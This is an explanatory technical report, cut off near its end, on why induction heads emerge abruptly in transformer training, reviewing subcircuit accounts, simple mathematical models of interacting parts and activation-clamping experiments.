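# Why induction heads appear suddenly in training: the interacting-subcircuits explanation

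## What an induction head does and why its sudden appearance needs explaining

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the input and copies the token that followed, so after "A B … A" the model becomes more likely to produce "B". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), first described these heads. Researchers care about them mainly as a mechanism for in-context learning, which means using information in the input to do a task without changing the model's weights.

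At first a model in training has no induction heads, and then several form within a short stretch. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) attributes this abruptness to three parts of the mechanism that depend on one another during learning.

### Tokens, loss, attention and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically about 50,000. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. Training uses gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), moves every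 weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Each position in the sequence has its own residual stream, a vector that starts as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer then adds its output to the vector. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. Because layers add to the stream, one vector can hold several pieces of information at once, in different directions.

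Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position $t$, a head computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

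Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A head "attends to" a position when the weight there is large. The head uses these weights to sum the values, $\sum_s A_{t,s} v_s$, applies another linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream at position $t$. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, and the values determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues stressed that these two roles are separable, and the 2024 explanation relies heavily on this separation.

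### Five steps through "A 0 B 1 A"

Singh and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of this form. The letters stand for items (images of handwritten characters, in their experiments) and the digits for labels. The network receives A with its label 0, B with its label 1, then A again, and has to supply the missing label. The labels are random in each sequence, so memorising that A goes with 0 is no help. The correct answer can only come from the input, and an induction circuit gets to it in five steps:

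1. A head in layer 1 attends, from each position, to the position just before it.
2. That head copies what it finds into the later position's residual stream. The position holding 0 now also carries a record that A came before it, and the position holding 1 carries a record of B.
3. A head in layer 2 reads its query, key and value from the right places. The query at the final position comes from that position's own token, A. The keys come from the records that layer 1 wrote. The values come from the tokens themselves, which at the second and fourth positions are the labels.
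4. The query matches the key that carries the same item, so the head attends to the second position.
5. The head copies the value it finds there to the output, which raises the score of label 0.

| Position | Token | Record of the token before (key) | Same as the query A? | Content available to copy (value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no | A |
| 2 | 0 | A | yes | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | no | B |
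| 4 | 1 | B | no | 1 |
| 5 | A (supplies the query) | 1 | no | A |

After layer 1, the stream at the second position holds "0" and "A came before" added together in one vector. In step 3, the layer-2 head has to learn which directions in that vector to read for which purpose. If it computed its keys from the tokens' own identities, the final A would match the first A, and the head would copy A, which isn't a label. As Elhage and colleagues explain, the head instead computes its keys from tokens shifted one place back, so a search for A finds the token that followed it.

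Steps 1 and 2 make up a previous-token head, and steps 3 to 5 make up an induction head. Together, the two heads form an induction circuit. Only half of the previous-token head's copying matters here, because the task doesn't require a record of which label preceded B. Singh and colleagues found that their networks did not reliably learn to copy labels forward.

### Why one layer is not enough

All the heads in a layer work in parallel on the same input, so in a one-layer network the key at the second position depends only on the token 0 and its place in the sequence. The key contains no information about the preceding A that could be matched. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models instead learn fixed associations between an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token. These models can raise the probability of a word because it appeared earlier and plausibly fits here,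 but they don't take into account what followed the current token last time.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can solve the task on inputs of length $n$ only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, constant $h$ and $m$ suffice and $p$ need only grow like $\log n$, so the required $hmp$ is exponentially smaller.

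The proof uses a problem from communication complexity. Alice holds $k$ bits, Bob wants one of them, and only Alice may send a message. Since she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, she must send at least $k$ bits in the worst case. The proof turns this into an induction task by interleaving Alice's bits with markers that Bob chooses. He puts a "?" just before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and a final "?" at the end of the sequence. A network that performs induction must then output the bit he wants. Each attention head computes a weighted average over positions, which splits into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that depends on Bob's. Alice can summarise her part for all the heads in a number of bits proportional to $hmp$, and Bob can finish the computation himself. If the network is correct, her message must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits, so $hmp$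 must be large.

The theorem rules out very little for five-token inputs, but for text of realistic length it implies that an induction circuit of modest size has to span two layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are still enough when the match has to cover several preceding tokens instead of one.

### Three changes in one window of training

The main evidence that the circuit appears abruptly comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training. The paper measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, because a model that uses context well should predict late tokens more easily. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training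 it rose to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of the run, at nearly the same value in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues scored every head on repeated sequences of random tokens by how strongly it attended to the token that had followed the current token's first occurrence. Some heads' scores rose sharply as in-context learning improved. The loss also fell visibly faster during this window, creating a bump that was the curve's only departure from its usual pattern of ever slower descent. The exceptions were one-layer models, which had no induction heads, no bump, and little in-context learning.

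Researchers call such an episode a phase change, meaning a rapid fall in loss after a plateau, where the loss barely falls. They don't use the term in its physics sense. The plateau is hard to see in a language model because the loss averages over everything the model is learning at the time, and most of that keeps improving. A visible bump in this average therefore suggests a large change in behaviour.

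Changes in the models' predictions for individual words are consistent with this. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better during the window at finishing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying from earlier context would produce this second effect, but a general improvement in language skill wouldn't obviously do so.

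It is less certain how much of the gain in in-context learning comes from induction heads, and the evidence is weaker for larger models. In small models, Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from the trained network and measured the effect. For small attention-only models (those without the layers that process each position separately), this gave strong causal evidence that nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. For small models with those layers, it also gave causal evidence that induction heads contribute, but weaker evidence that they account for most of the in-context learning. They did not remove heads from the large models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational, and in some cases it comes from only about 15 snapshots of a whole training run. Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the window is when a model first learns to combine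 layers at all, and that induction heads are one result among several.

Barez and colleagues point out that even the removal experiments have a limit. Deleting a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that point, but not whether the circuit's formation produced the ability. Olsson and colleagues addressed this separately by changing the architecture so that the circuit was easier to form.

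None of these doubts touches the abruptness of the heads' own arrival, which the scores record directly.

### Why gradual training should produce an abrupt change

Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so we would expect an ability that depends on those weights to improve gradually. Olsson and colleagues remark that most things in machine learning improve this way. They also looked for an outside trigger and found none. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings, and it appeared again when they trained some of the small models on different data.

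The change is abrupt relative to the length of training. The window spans 2.5 billion tokens and many updates, but for the large models it falls within perhaps the first 1 or 2 per cent of training, and the heads' scores hardly change before or after it. Something has to delay the circuit and then let it form quickly.

Before 2024, the usual explanation was that an induction circuit needs two heads in different layers and that neither is useful alone. Singh and colleagues attribute this view to Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022); Nanda had worked on both of the Anthropic papers. Roughly, the argument is that gradient descent barely strengthens the previous-token head until a later head reads its records of preceding tokens, because clearer records don't reduce the loss before then. The later head, in turn, has nothing to match until those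 records exist. Each head therefore improves slowly while the other is poor. Once both work slightly, improving one makes improvements to the other more useful, so learning speeds up.

In ordinary text, attention to the previous token may well lower the loss even without an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found a head that attended to either the current token or the previous one in a one-layer language model, where no induction head could have read its output. In the task with labelled pairs, though, only the final prediction counts towards the loss, so a record that A came before 0 lowers the loss only if a later head uses it.

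The 2024 paper keeps the idea of mutual dependence and changes the list of parts. It groups the five steps into three subcircuits:

- Subcircuit A, the previous-token part, consists of steps 1 and 2: attending to the preceding token and copying it forward.
- Subcircuit B, the match part, consists of step 4 and the query and key portion of step 3: reading the query and the keys from the right places and matching them.
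- Subcircuit C, the copy part, consists of step 5 and the value portion of step 3: reading the label and sending it to the output.

The older account separated only the two layers. This one also divides the second-layer head into matching and copying, either of which can fail on its own. Suppose A and B work perfectly and the head puts all its attention on the second position, but the weights that read and output the value are still close to their random starting point. The accurate attention then does nothing to make the network predict label 0. A head that copies well but cannot match will pass on a blend of 0 and 1, and guessing between those is right half the time. Singh and colleagues arrived at this grouping through clamping, which means holding chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training so that the network has to learn only what remains. They "believe the phase change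 is primarily determined by" the interaction of the three subcircuits.

Earlier work had often proposed something like A and B. C was new, because most researchers had assumed copying was easy and had concentrated on how the circuit finds the right token. That assumption was reasonable, since Elhage and colleagues had examined a one-layer model in which 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy to a significant degree. Copying was therefore common in networks with no induction heads. But how often a skill appears in trained networks is poor evidence of how long a particular second-layer head takes to learn it, especially while it still attends to the wrong tokens.

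Copying also involved more than reading off a label. Singh and colleagues deleted the output of the layer-1 heads in a trained network but kept the layer-2 attention weights fixed, so matching was unaffected. Accuracy still fell from almost 100 per cent to 55 per cent, which means that much of what the second layer copied had come through layer 1, mostly through heads other than the previous-token heads. Elhage and colleagues had found no significant routing of this kind in their two-layer language model.

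## Mathematical models of parts that must be learned together

We can use small mathematical models to predict how long the delay should last and how sharp the change should be, which we can't do from the verbal argument that two heads slow each other's learning. The simplest model replaces the network with a product of a few adjustable quantities, so the output is right only when all of them are right at once.

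Singh and colleagues took this idea from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris (2022), who used it to explain loss curves that stay flat and then fall. In their two-part version, the learner has to reproduce a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $a^*_i b^*_j$, where the stars mark fixed targets. It can adjust two vectors, $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$, and the loss is the squared error. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $\mathbf a$ changes at the rate

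$$\frac{d\mathbf a}{dt} = (\mathbf b^*\cdot\mathbf b)\,\mathbf a^* - |\mathbf b|^2\,\mathbf a$$

The first term pulls $\mathbf a$ towards its target, but only in proportion to how far $\mathbf b$ already points towards its own. The second term shrinks $\mathbf a$. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the pull is almost zero at the start. The loss dips as the random starting values decay, then plateaus while the small correct components grow. Once each is large enough to speed up the other, the loss falls quickly.

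This doesn't happen for every matrix. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of products of two vectors that add up to it. In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, Jermyn and Shlegeris found a longer plateau at rank 10 than at rank 1, but none at rank 100, the maximum. Their explanation is that 100 random vectors span the whole space, so every part gets a useful gradient from the beginning. The products also finish at different times, which makes the drop more gradual. However, when Jermyn switched to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, the plateau at rank 100 came back in every example tried.

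So needing several parts at once does not guarantee a plateau, and the optimiser also matters. Both points are relevant to transformers, because a head's weight matrices may have to learn many directions at once, and Singh and colleagues trained their networks with Adam.

### Why three factors wait longer than two

Singh and colleagues extended the model to three vectors:

$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

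The slope of this loss with respect to any entry of $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ or $\mathbf c$ is a sum of terms that each contain a product of entries from the other two vectors, so every slope is zero when all three vectors are zero. If each vector then moves a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way to its target, the product grows to $\varepsilon^3$ of its target and the loss falls by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$. If one of the vectors moves in the opposite direction instead, the loss rises by about the same amount. The origin is therefore a saddle point.

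With two vectors, the loss would change as $\varepsilon^2$, so the surface would curve downwards in some direction. With three, both the slope and the curvature are zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) describes the same extra flatness in networks with more than two layers, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

An example with single numbers, computed for this report and not taken from a published result, shows how much this matters. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ start at the same small number. They stay equal, and their common value $x$ follows $dx/dt = x^2(1-x^3)$. The table gives the time each learned value takes to reach one half, with the other factors fixed at 1.

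| Factors to learn | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| three | 98 | 998 |
| two | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| one | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With three factors, $x$ at first grows at the rate $x^2$, so $1/x$ falls by one per unit of time and takes 98 units to fall from 100 to 2. With two factors, $x$ grows exponentially, so a start ten times smaller adds only a little over two units. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that the same contrast holds generally for deep linear networks, with the escape time depending on the logarithm of the starting size at depth two and on a power of the starting size at greater depth.

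The three-factor loss also has the right shape, a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. After 90 units of time, each value is only 0.1, and the loss has fallen from 0.500 to 0.499. At 98 units, the loss is 0.38. Just 1.4 units later, each value is 0.9 and the loss is 0.04.

If we fix $b$ and $c$ at 1, the plateau disappears. The remaining value follows $da/dt = 1-a$, so it closes a constant share of its remaining distance to 1 per unit of time, and the loss decays smoothly. In the vector model, Singh and colleagues likewise found an exponential curve only when they fixed two vectors. Fixing one still left a plateau and a drop. They clamped parts of the transformer for the same reason. If an abrupt change comes from interacting parts, then a part learned alongside perfect versions of the others should improve smoothly.

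A progress measure computed on checkpoints of an ordinary run can't make this distinction. If we set $b$ and $c$ to 1 at each checkpoint of the three-factor run and record the loss, the curve is still flat and then falls suddenly, because $a$ itself stayed near zero for most of the run. Singh and colleagues got this result with two measures in the vector model. A sudden change in a progress measure may therefore mean only that learning the part depended on progress in the others.

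The times in the table do not apply to Adam, which rescales small gradients and so would raise the three values without the long delay near zero. The loss would still start flat, because it depends on the cube of a small number, but the flat stretch would be shorter relative to the drop.

### From a trained network to three numbers

A product of three numbers contains no attention and no data. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, instead started from a trained network and simplified it in two stages. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. It saw eight item-label pairs and then an item to label, with 32 possible labels overall. Accuracy on new items rose slowly and then jumped. Reddy followed four progress measures:

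- attention from each token to the one before it, in layer 1
- attention from the final item to the correct label, in layer 2
- total attention from the final item to all the labels in the context
- the probability that the network answers with some label from the context

The last two rose during the slow phase, as the network learned to guess among the eight labels it had just seen instead of all 32, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The first two, which indicate an induction circuit, rose only at the jump.

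To test whether the jump depended on the slow phase, Reddy kept the classifier but replaced the attention layers with formulas containing three adjustable numbers, one for each of the first three measures. The jump still occurred, even when Reddy fixed the number for attention to labels in general at zero, so a change in that attention can't be what triggers the circuit.

Reddy removed the benefit of guessing from the context by using only eight labels, all of which appeared in every context. Two of six runs then learned to use the context properly, and the other four drifted slowly to a worse solution. The full network also learned the task reliably only when there were more labels than pairs. Reddy concludes that the easier skill, guessing, acts as an "intrinsic curriculum" for the harder one.

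The second stage reduces the classifier to a single number as well. Let $a$ be the strength of attention to the previous token, $b$ the strength of matching, and $c$ how well the classifier recognises labels, so that the letters line up with subcircuits A, B and C. With $N$ pairs in the context and $M$ labels overall, the model is

$$y = \frac{b\,e^{a}}{e^{a}+N},\qquad z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,c,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,c$$

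$$\mathcal L=\log\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(M-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the score that the final item's query gives to the correct label. The margin $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over labels absent from the context. Reddy calls these "three nested logits", where a logit is a score that goes into an exponential. The exponential containing $a$ sits inside the one containing $b$, which sits inside the one containing $c$.

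The nesting makes the parts depend on each other much like the factors in a product. For instance, with $N=8$ and $b=5$, the correct label gets about 10 per cent of the attention when $a$ is zero and about 90 per cent when $a$ is large. The exponentials also create what Reddy calls "cliffs" in the loss, where a small further change in a score has a large effect.

When all three numbers are zero, $a$ and $b$ have no gradient. The gradient that pushes $c$ upwards has size

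$$\frac{M-N}{M(2N+1)}$$

If there are more labels than pairs, $c$ starts to rise immediately, because recognising the labels in the context rules out the absent ones. This slow rise eventually brings the model to the cliff, where $b$ and $a$ grow quickly. If there are as many labels as pairs ($M=N$), the gradient is zero at the origin, which is a saddle point. Small differences in the starting values then determine whether the model reaches the induction solution or a bad minimum.

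The same formula can produce either a wait at a saddle or an ordered start, depending on the data. Singh and colleagues used five labels and two pairs, which puts their task in the second case. Their network did first learn to guess between the two labels in the context, and its plateau came at 50 per cent accuracy instead of the 20 per cent expected from choosing among all five. Because the network had already learned this before the plateau began, the plateau doesn't correspond exactly to the origin of the product model.

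### Why copying comes first and the previous-token part last

Reddy chose the three numbers to fit what the trained network did. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a very similar set from gradient descent. Their network has two attention layers and a linear output. It simplifies the standard transformer by using one matrix in place of the query and key matrices, omitting the value matrices, and concatenating each layer's output with its input instead of adding the two.

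With vectors of length $D$ this network has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D=32$. The first theorem shows that training nevertheless stays within 19 dimensions, whatever the value of $D$. It needs three assumptions:

1. All weights start at exactly zero.
2. Every step uses the average gradient over all possible data.
3. The data distribution looks the same after any rotation of the item, label or position vectors.

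The proof uses a symmetry of the data: rotating the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so the average gradient must stay the same. Rotating the inputs also rotates the blocks of the gradient, and the only matrices that stay the same under every rotation are multiples of the identity. Each block connecting items and labels therefore has one free parameter. Blocks for positions have up to two, because position codes also have a fixed relation between neighbours, and blocks that mix content with position are zero. Weights that start at zero keep this pattern throughout training.

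In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and they were the strengths of previous-token attention, matching and copying. Training those three alone gave nearly the same loss curve, with a slightly earlier drop. The theorem does not prove this reduction from 19 numbers to three, which was only observed in the experiments.

A second theorem gives the order in which these three numbers emerge when only they are trainable. It also assumes gradient flow, inputs that are exactly perpendicular and of unit length, and a final item that always matches the last pair. (The network can't use the fixed position of the match, because the position codes are random.) Muşat and colleagues count a number as having emerged when it passes one half. Copying emerges first, in a time of order $N$, followed by matching and then previous-token attention, both in times of order $N^2$. The finished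 circuit uses them in the reverse order.

Each delay has its own cause. Using $a$, $b$ and $c$ as before, the share of attention on the correct label is

$$\frac{s}{s+2N-1},\qquad s=\exp\left(\frac{b\,e^{a}}{e^{a}+2N-2}\right)$$

When all weights are zero, every attention score is equal, so the second layer averages the $2N$ earlier tokens. Copying this average to the output reduces the loss slightly because the average includes the correct label. Copying therefore has a nonzero gradient from the start of training, but the gradient is only of order $1/N$ because the correct label is one of $2N$ tokens.

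**Matching.** Once copying works, more attention to the correct label lowers the loss. The untrained first layer also averages over tokens, so the correct label already carries a faint record of its item, of strength about $1/(2N)$. Matching can use that record, but raising the score of one token among $2N$ shifts only a fraction of order $1/N$ of the attention. The gradient scales with the product of these two factors, so it is of order $1/N^2$.

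**Previous-token attention.** As in the older two-head account, this part depends on the second layer being learned first. Here the gradient on $a$ is proportional to $b$, so $a$ grows only after $b$ has grown. The two then reinforce each other, because the gradients on both contain the factor $e^a$ and a rise in $a$ speeds up both.

The circuit can meet the theorem's definition of "emerged" while the loss has hardly moved. For large $N$ the equations give $a\approx b^2/2$ early on, so $a$ reaches one half when $b$ is about 1. With 16 pairs, the correct label then gets about 3.3 per cent of the attention, compared with 3.1 per cent under a plain average. The theorem is therefore best read as an account of the slow build-up. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that timescales of this kind cannot distinguish a true transition from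 a gradual crossover, since both could take equally long.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions behind the first theorem. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, proved a similar low-dimensional result for attention-only transformers with separate query, key, value and projection matrices and the usual cross-entropy loss. They proved that training that starts in the low-dimensional space stays there, but showed only in experiments that training from elsewhere moves towards it.

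### Where the models disagree

In the product model, no part can be learned if all three start at exactly zero, because each needs both of the others. An attention head with zero weights, however, still averages its inputs. The two attention parts in Muşat and colleagues' model therefore work very weakly from the start, which is enough for learning to begin. The model learns copying first, then matching, then previous-token attention, whereas equal factors in a product grow together.

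The two sets of equations therefore predict different results if we supply a part ready-made. The table shows how long the remaining parts then take to reach one half, calculated here from the equations.

| Supplied from the start | Three-factor product, starting from 0.01 | Muşat and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 98 | order $N^2$ |
| copying | 4.1 | order $N^2$ |
| previous-token attention | 4.1 | order $N$ |
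| previous-token attention and matching | 0.7 | does not depend on $N$ |

In the product model, supplying either part has the same effect. In the other model, supplying previous-token attention saves a lot of training time, while supplying copying saves little because copying is not the slow step. This difference between the models would be clear only with long contexts. Singh and colleagues used two pairs, and $N$ and $N^2$ differ little when $N=2$.

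The disagreement comes partly from the simplifications. In Muşat and colleagues' network, copying can be learned from weights of exactly zero because a single matrix does it. A standard transformer copies through a value matrix and an output matrix, and if both are zero, neither gets a gradient. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention with small but non-zero starting weights. Training begins near a saddle at the origin, and the other weights leave it first while the query and key weights stay tiny. This supports an ordered start, but only after a delay. Merging the query and key matrices may also matter. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a comparison in linear attention, which omits the softmax exponentials, where merged and separate matrices followed markedly different learning trajectories.

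Each model also simplifies what a real network has to learn. The product model has no attention, and its parts are interchangeable. Reddy's final model leaves out random variation in training and the irrelevant items that leak into the average. In both Reddy's models and Muşat and colleagues', whatever the first layer attends to is automatically placed in a separate slot, so the network doesn't have to learn to copy it forward or keep it separate from the token's own content, which are the functions of subcircuits A and B. None of these models has several heads competing in one layer, and *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing blocks of parameters or treating heads as independent can hide such interactions.

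The product model's most useful prediction, that a part learned on its own improves smoothly, also depends on the type of attention. Lavie and colleagues trained a single attention layer only to copy the previous token. As they increased the amount of training data, the loss dropped abruptly at around 300 sequences with ordinary softmax attention, while with linear attention the copying pattern developed gradually. Because the drop came with more data rather than more training time, it doesn't directly contradict the prediction, but it shows that softmax can make the learning of even one part abrupt.

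In Muşat and colleagues' equations, the number of pairs in the context affects how much the learning of a single part speeds up during training. Suppose previous-token attention and copying are both perfect and only matching remains to be learned. With 16 pairs, the gradient on matching becomes about five times steeper before it declines, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. With two pairs, the gradient steepens by only about 5 per cent. We should therefore expect a smooth curve for a single part in a task as short as Singh and colleagues', but not necessarily with longer contexts.

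## Experiments that supply parts of the circuit during training

In the product model, a part improves smoothly when the other parts are already finished. Singh and colleagues tested whether the parts of a real transformer behave the same way. They trained a small network repeatedly, clamped a different group of activations each time, and compared the loss curves. The idea came from optogenetics, a neuroscience technique that uses light to control chosen neurons.

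### The task and the trained network

The network was attention-only, with two layers of eight heads each. For the task with labelled pairs, Singh and colleagues used five labels and 50 characters, or classes, from the Omniglot dataset, with one image of each character. They held back a fifth of the label pairs for testing. The remaining 8 label pairs, combined with 1,225 pairs of characters and 8 ways of arranging them, gave 78,400 training sequences.

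After the plateau at 50 per cent, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. The network also worked on characters and label pairs that were not in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the sequences.

The model ended up with more induction heads than it needed. It scored about 98 per cent with only the strongest layer-2 head switched on, and about the same with only that head switched off, because the seven weaker heads could together replace it. Any one of the eight could also learn the task from scratch with the other seven disabled, though more slowly. For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues focused on the circuit built around the strongest head, which goes through a phase change even on its own.

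### Supplying the steps in turn

Subcircuit A attends to the previous token and copies it forward, B matches the query to the right key, and C copies the label to the output.

Singh and colleagues began with the first half of A. They forced one layer-1 head to put all its attention on the previous token from the start of training, and the phase change kept much the same shape. Forcing all eight layer-1 heads to do this slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of them normally help with copying.

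Next they supplied all of subcircuit A, which took two passes through the network. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", they first gave layer 2 the sequence "A A 0 B A", in which the second, third and fourth positions hold the preceding token from the original, and saved the attention weights that layer 2 computed. Then they gave layer 2 the original sequence and made it use the saved weights to collect its values. The loss still had a plateau, but the drop after it took about 75,000 "iterations" instead of 200,000. These iterations must be sequences and not weight updates, because an ordinary run used a million sequences in batches of 32, or only about 31,000 updates.

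One experiment supplied all the matching by fixing the layer-2 head's attention entirely on the correct label, which left only copying to learn. The loss then fell along a smooth exponential curve. Another experiment supplied copying instead, by using the head's raw attention scores for the two labels in the context directly as the network's output scores for those labels. The loss plateaued briefly, then dropped over about 50,000 sequences. When A was supplied as well, leaving only B to learn, the curve became nearly smooth.

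| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B and C | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 sequences |
| attention to the previous token | rest of A, B and C | much the same |
| A | B and C | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| C | A and B | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| A and C | B | nearly smooth |
| A and B | C | smooth |

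The product model predicts this pattern. The network learned B or C gradually when it had only that part to learn, and abruptly when it had to learn another part as well.

A graded version of the matching clamp supports the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues fixed one layer-2 head's attention at various mixtures of the correct and incorrect labels and left the other heads free. With perfect attention, the loss fell exponentially. The loss fell more slowly as they made the attention less accurate, and when the head attended equally to both labels, the usual phase change returned, with the other heads doing the matching. The loss curve was also smooth when the head attended only to the wrong label, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

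### Why they clamped activations and not weights

A simpler way to supply subcircuit A would be to copy the first layer of a trained network into a new one and freeze it. Singh and colleagues tried this with three trained networks that had started from different random weights. The new network learned much faster when the copied layer came from the network with the same starting weights than when it came from either of the others.

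All three borrowed layers contained working previous-token heads. But a head can write its record of the previous token in many different directions in the residual stream, and the direction depends on the starting weights. A layer 2 with different starting weights must learn which direction to read from. Freezing the weights therefore mixes the effect of having a previous-token head with the effect of how well layer 2 happens to match it. Clamping activations avoids most of this problem.

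Progress measures also avoid this problem, and they take less compute because they need no extra training. Singh and colleagues computed two of them by correcting either the previous-token attention or the layer-2 attention at each checkpoint and recording the loss. The measures correctly showed that copying develops earlier than the rest of the circuit. However, both curves fell suddenly, as they had in the product model, so they did not show that copying is smooth on its own while the larger group of steps is not.

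### What the clamps leave open

No run supplies subcircuits B and C and leaves the network to learn only A, the previous-token part. This would be hard to do by clamping activations, because the obvious way to supply matching is to fix the layer-2 attention on the correct label, and then the network no longer needs a previous-token head. The evidence about A is therefore indirect. Supplying A shortens the drop, and learning it together with B brings back a plateau. Neither result shows that the network would learn A smoothly on its own. A contains two steps, attending and copying forward, which could depend on each other.

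The clamp that supplies A also makes the remaining task easier, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Layer 2 normally has to separate each token's own content from the record of the token before it, but the clamp delivers the two in separate passes. This separation may account for some of the drop from 200,000 to 75,000 sequences. It would also help explain why supplying the attention pattern alone changed so little.

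The copying clamp has a similar side effect. It rules out the three labels that are absent from the context, so the network starts by guessing between the two that are present. It also excludes the head's attention to the characters, which would normally dilute the answer. Because attention scores become output scores directly, the clamp removes one of the nested exponentials that create cliffs in Reddy's model. B may therefore look smoother under this clamp than it would in a complete network. Singh and colleagues also judged smoothness from the shape of the curves, without a numerical threshold. This matters most for B, whose curve they describe only as "more exponential".

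None of this explains away the smooth curve for C or the plateau that remains when A is supplied. The experiments give good evidence that copying interacts with the rest of the circuit, but weaker evidence that the circuit divides into exactly three smooth parts.

### How much copying exists on the plateau

A network that splits its guesses between the two labels in the context before the phase change must already be copying some information about those labels to the output. This agrees with Muşat and colleagues' model, where copying emerges first. If C were complete by then, the delay before the phase change would have to come from A and B alone.

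Two results suggest that C is only partly complete before the phase change. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct path from the layer-1 heads to the output, the loss rose at checkpoints from that period but hardly at all at the end of training. So part of the early guess came directly from layer 1, bypassing the layer-2 head whose copying C describes. Supplying C also shortened the drop in loss considerably. This should not have happened if C were already finished, though the clamp's side effects could explain some of the shortening.

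Even at the end of training, an induction head can copy poorly, at least when the rest of its layer is switched off. *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Singh, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports an experiment that gave each layer-2 head in turn perfect attention and switched off the other seven. Any errors then had to come from something other than matching. The strongest head failed on only 58 of the 78,400 sequences, but the others scored between 28 and 83 per cent.

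### More classes and more labels

Singh and colleagues also used the clamps to explain the timing of the phase change, which came later when they increased the number of classes or labels. Only more classes slowed the network down when it had just B to learn, and only more labels did when it had just C to learn. This makes sense because telling more characters apart requires more precise matching, and telling more labels apart requires more precise copying. Both changes caused delays when they supplied only A, so an experiment that treated the induction head as one unit would not have separated the two effects.

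The clamps nearly guarantee the two null results. When attention goes to the correct label regardless of the characters, the number of characters can hardly matter. Likewise, the copying clamp turns attention scores directly into answers, whatever the number of labels. The two delays are more informative because the clamps do not guarantee them. But a delay in C could mean either that the network takes longer to reach the plateau or that it stays there longer, and only a longer stay would show that copying delays the phase change itself.

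The main clamping results held for all five sets of starting weights that Singh and colleagues tried, and the order of the training data made little difference. The timing results were less consistent. With some starting weights, an unclamped network learned the task with 15 labels as quickly as with 10.

### A competing strategy that supplies two of the parts

The 2024 networks could solve their task only by using the context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes similar networks trained on 12,800 classes of 20 images each, with every class's label fixed throughout training. Each context still included a labelled example of the class in question, so these networks could either read the label from the context or store it in their weights.

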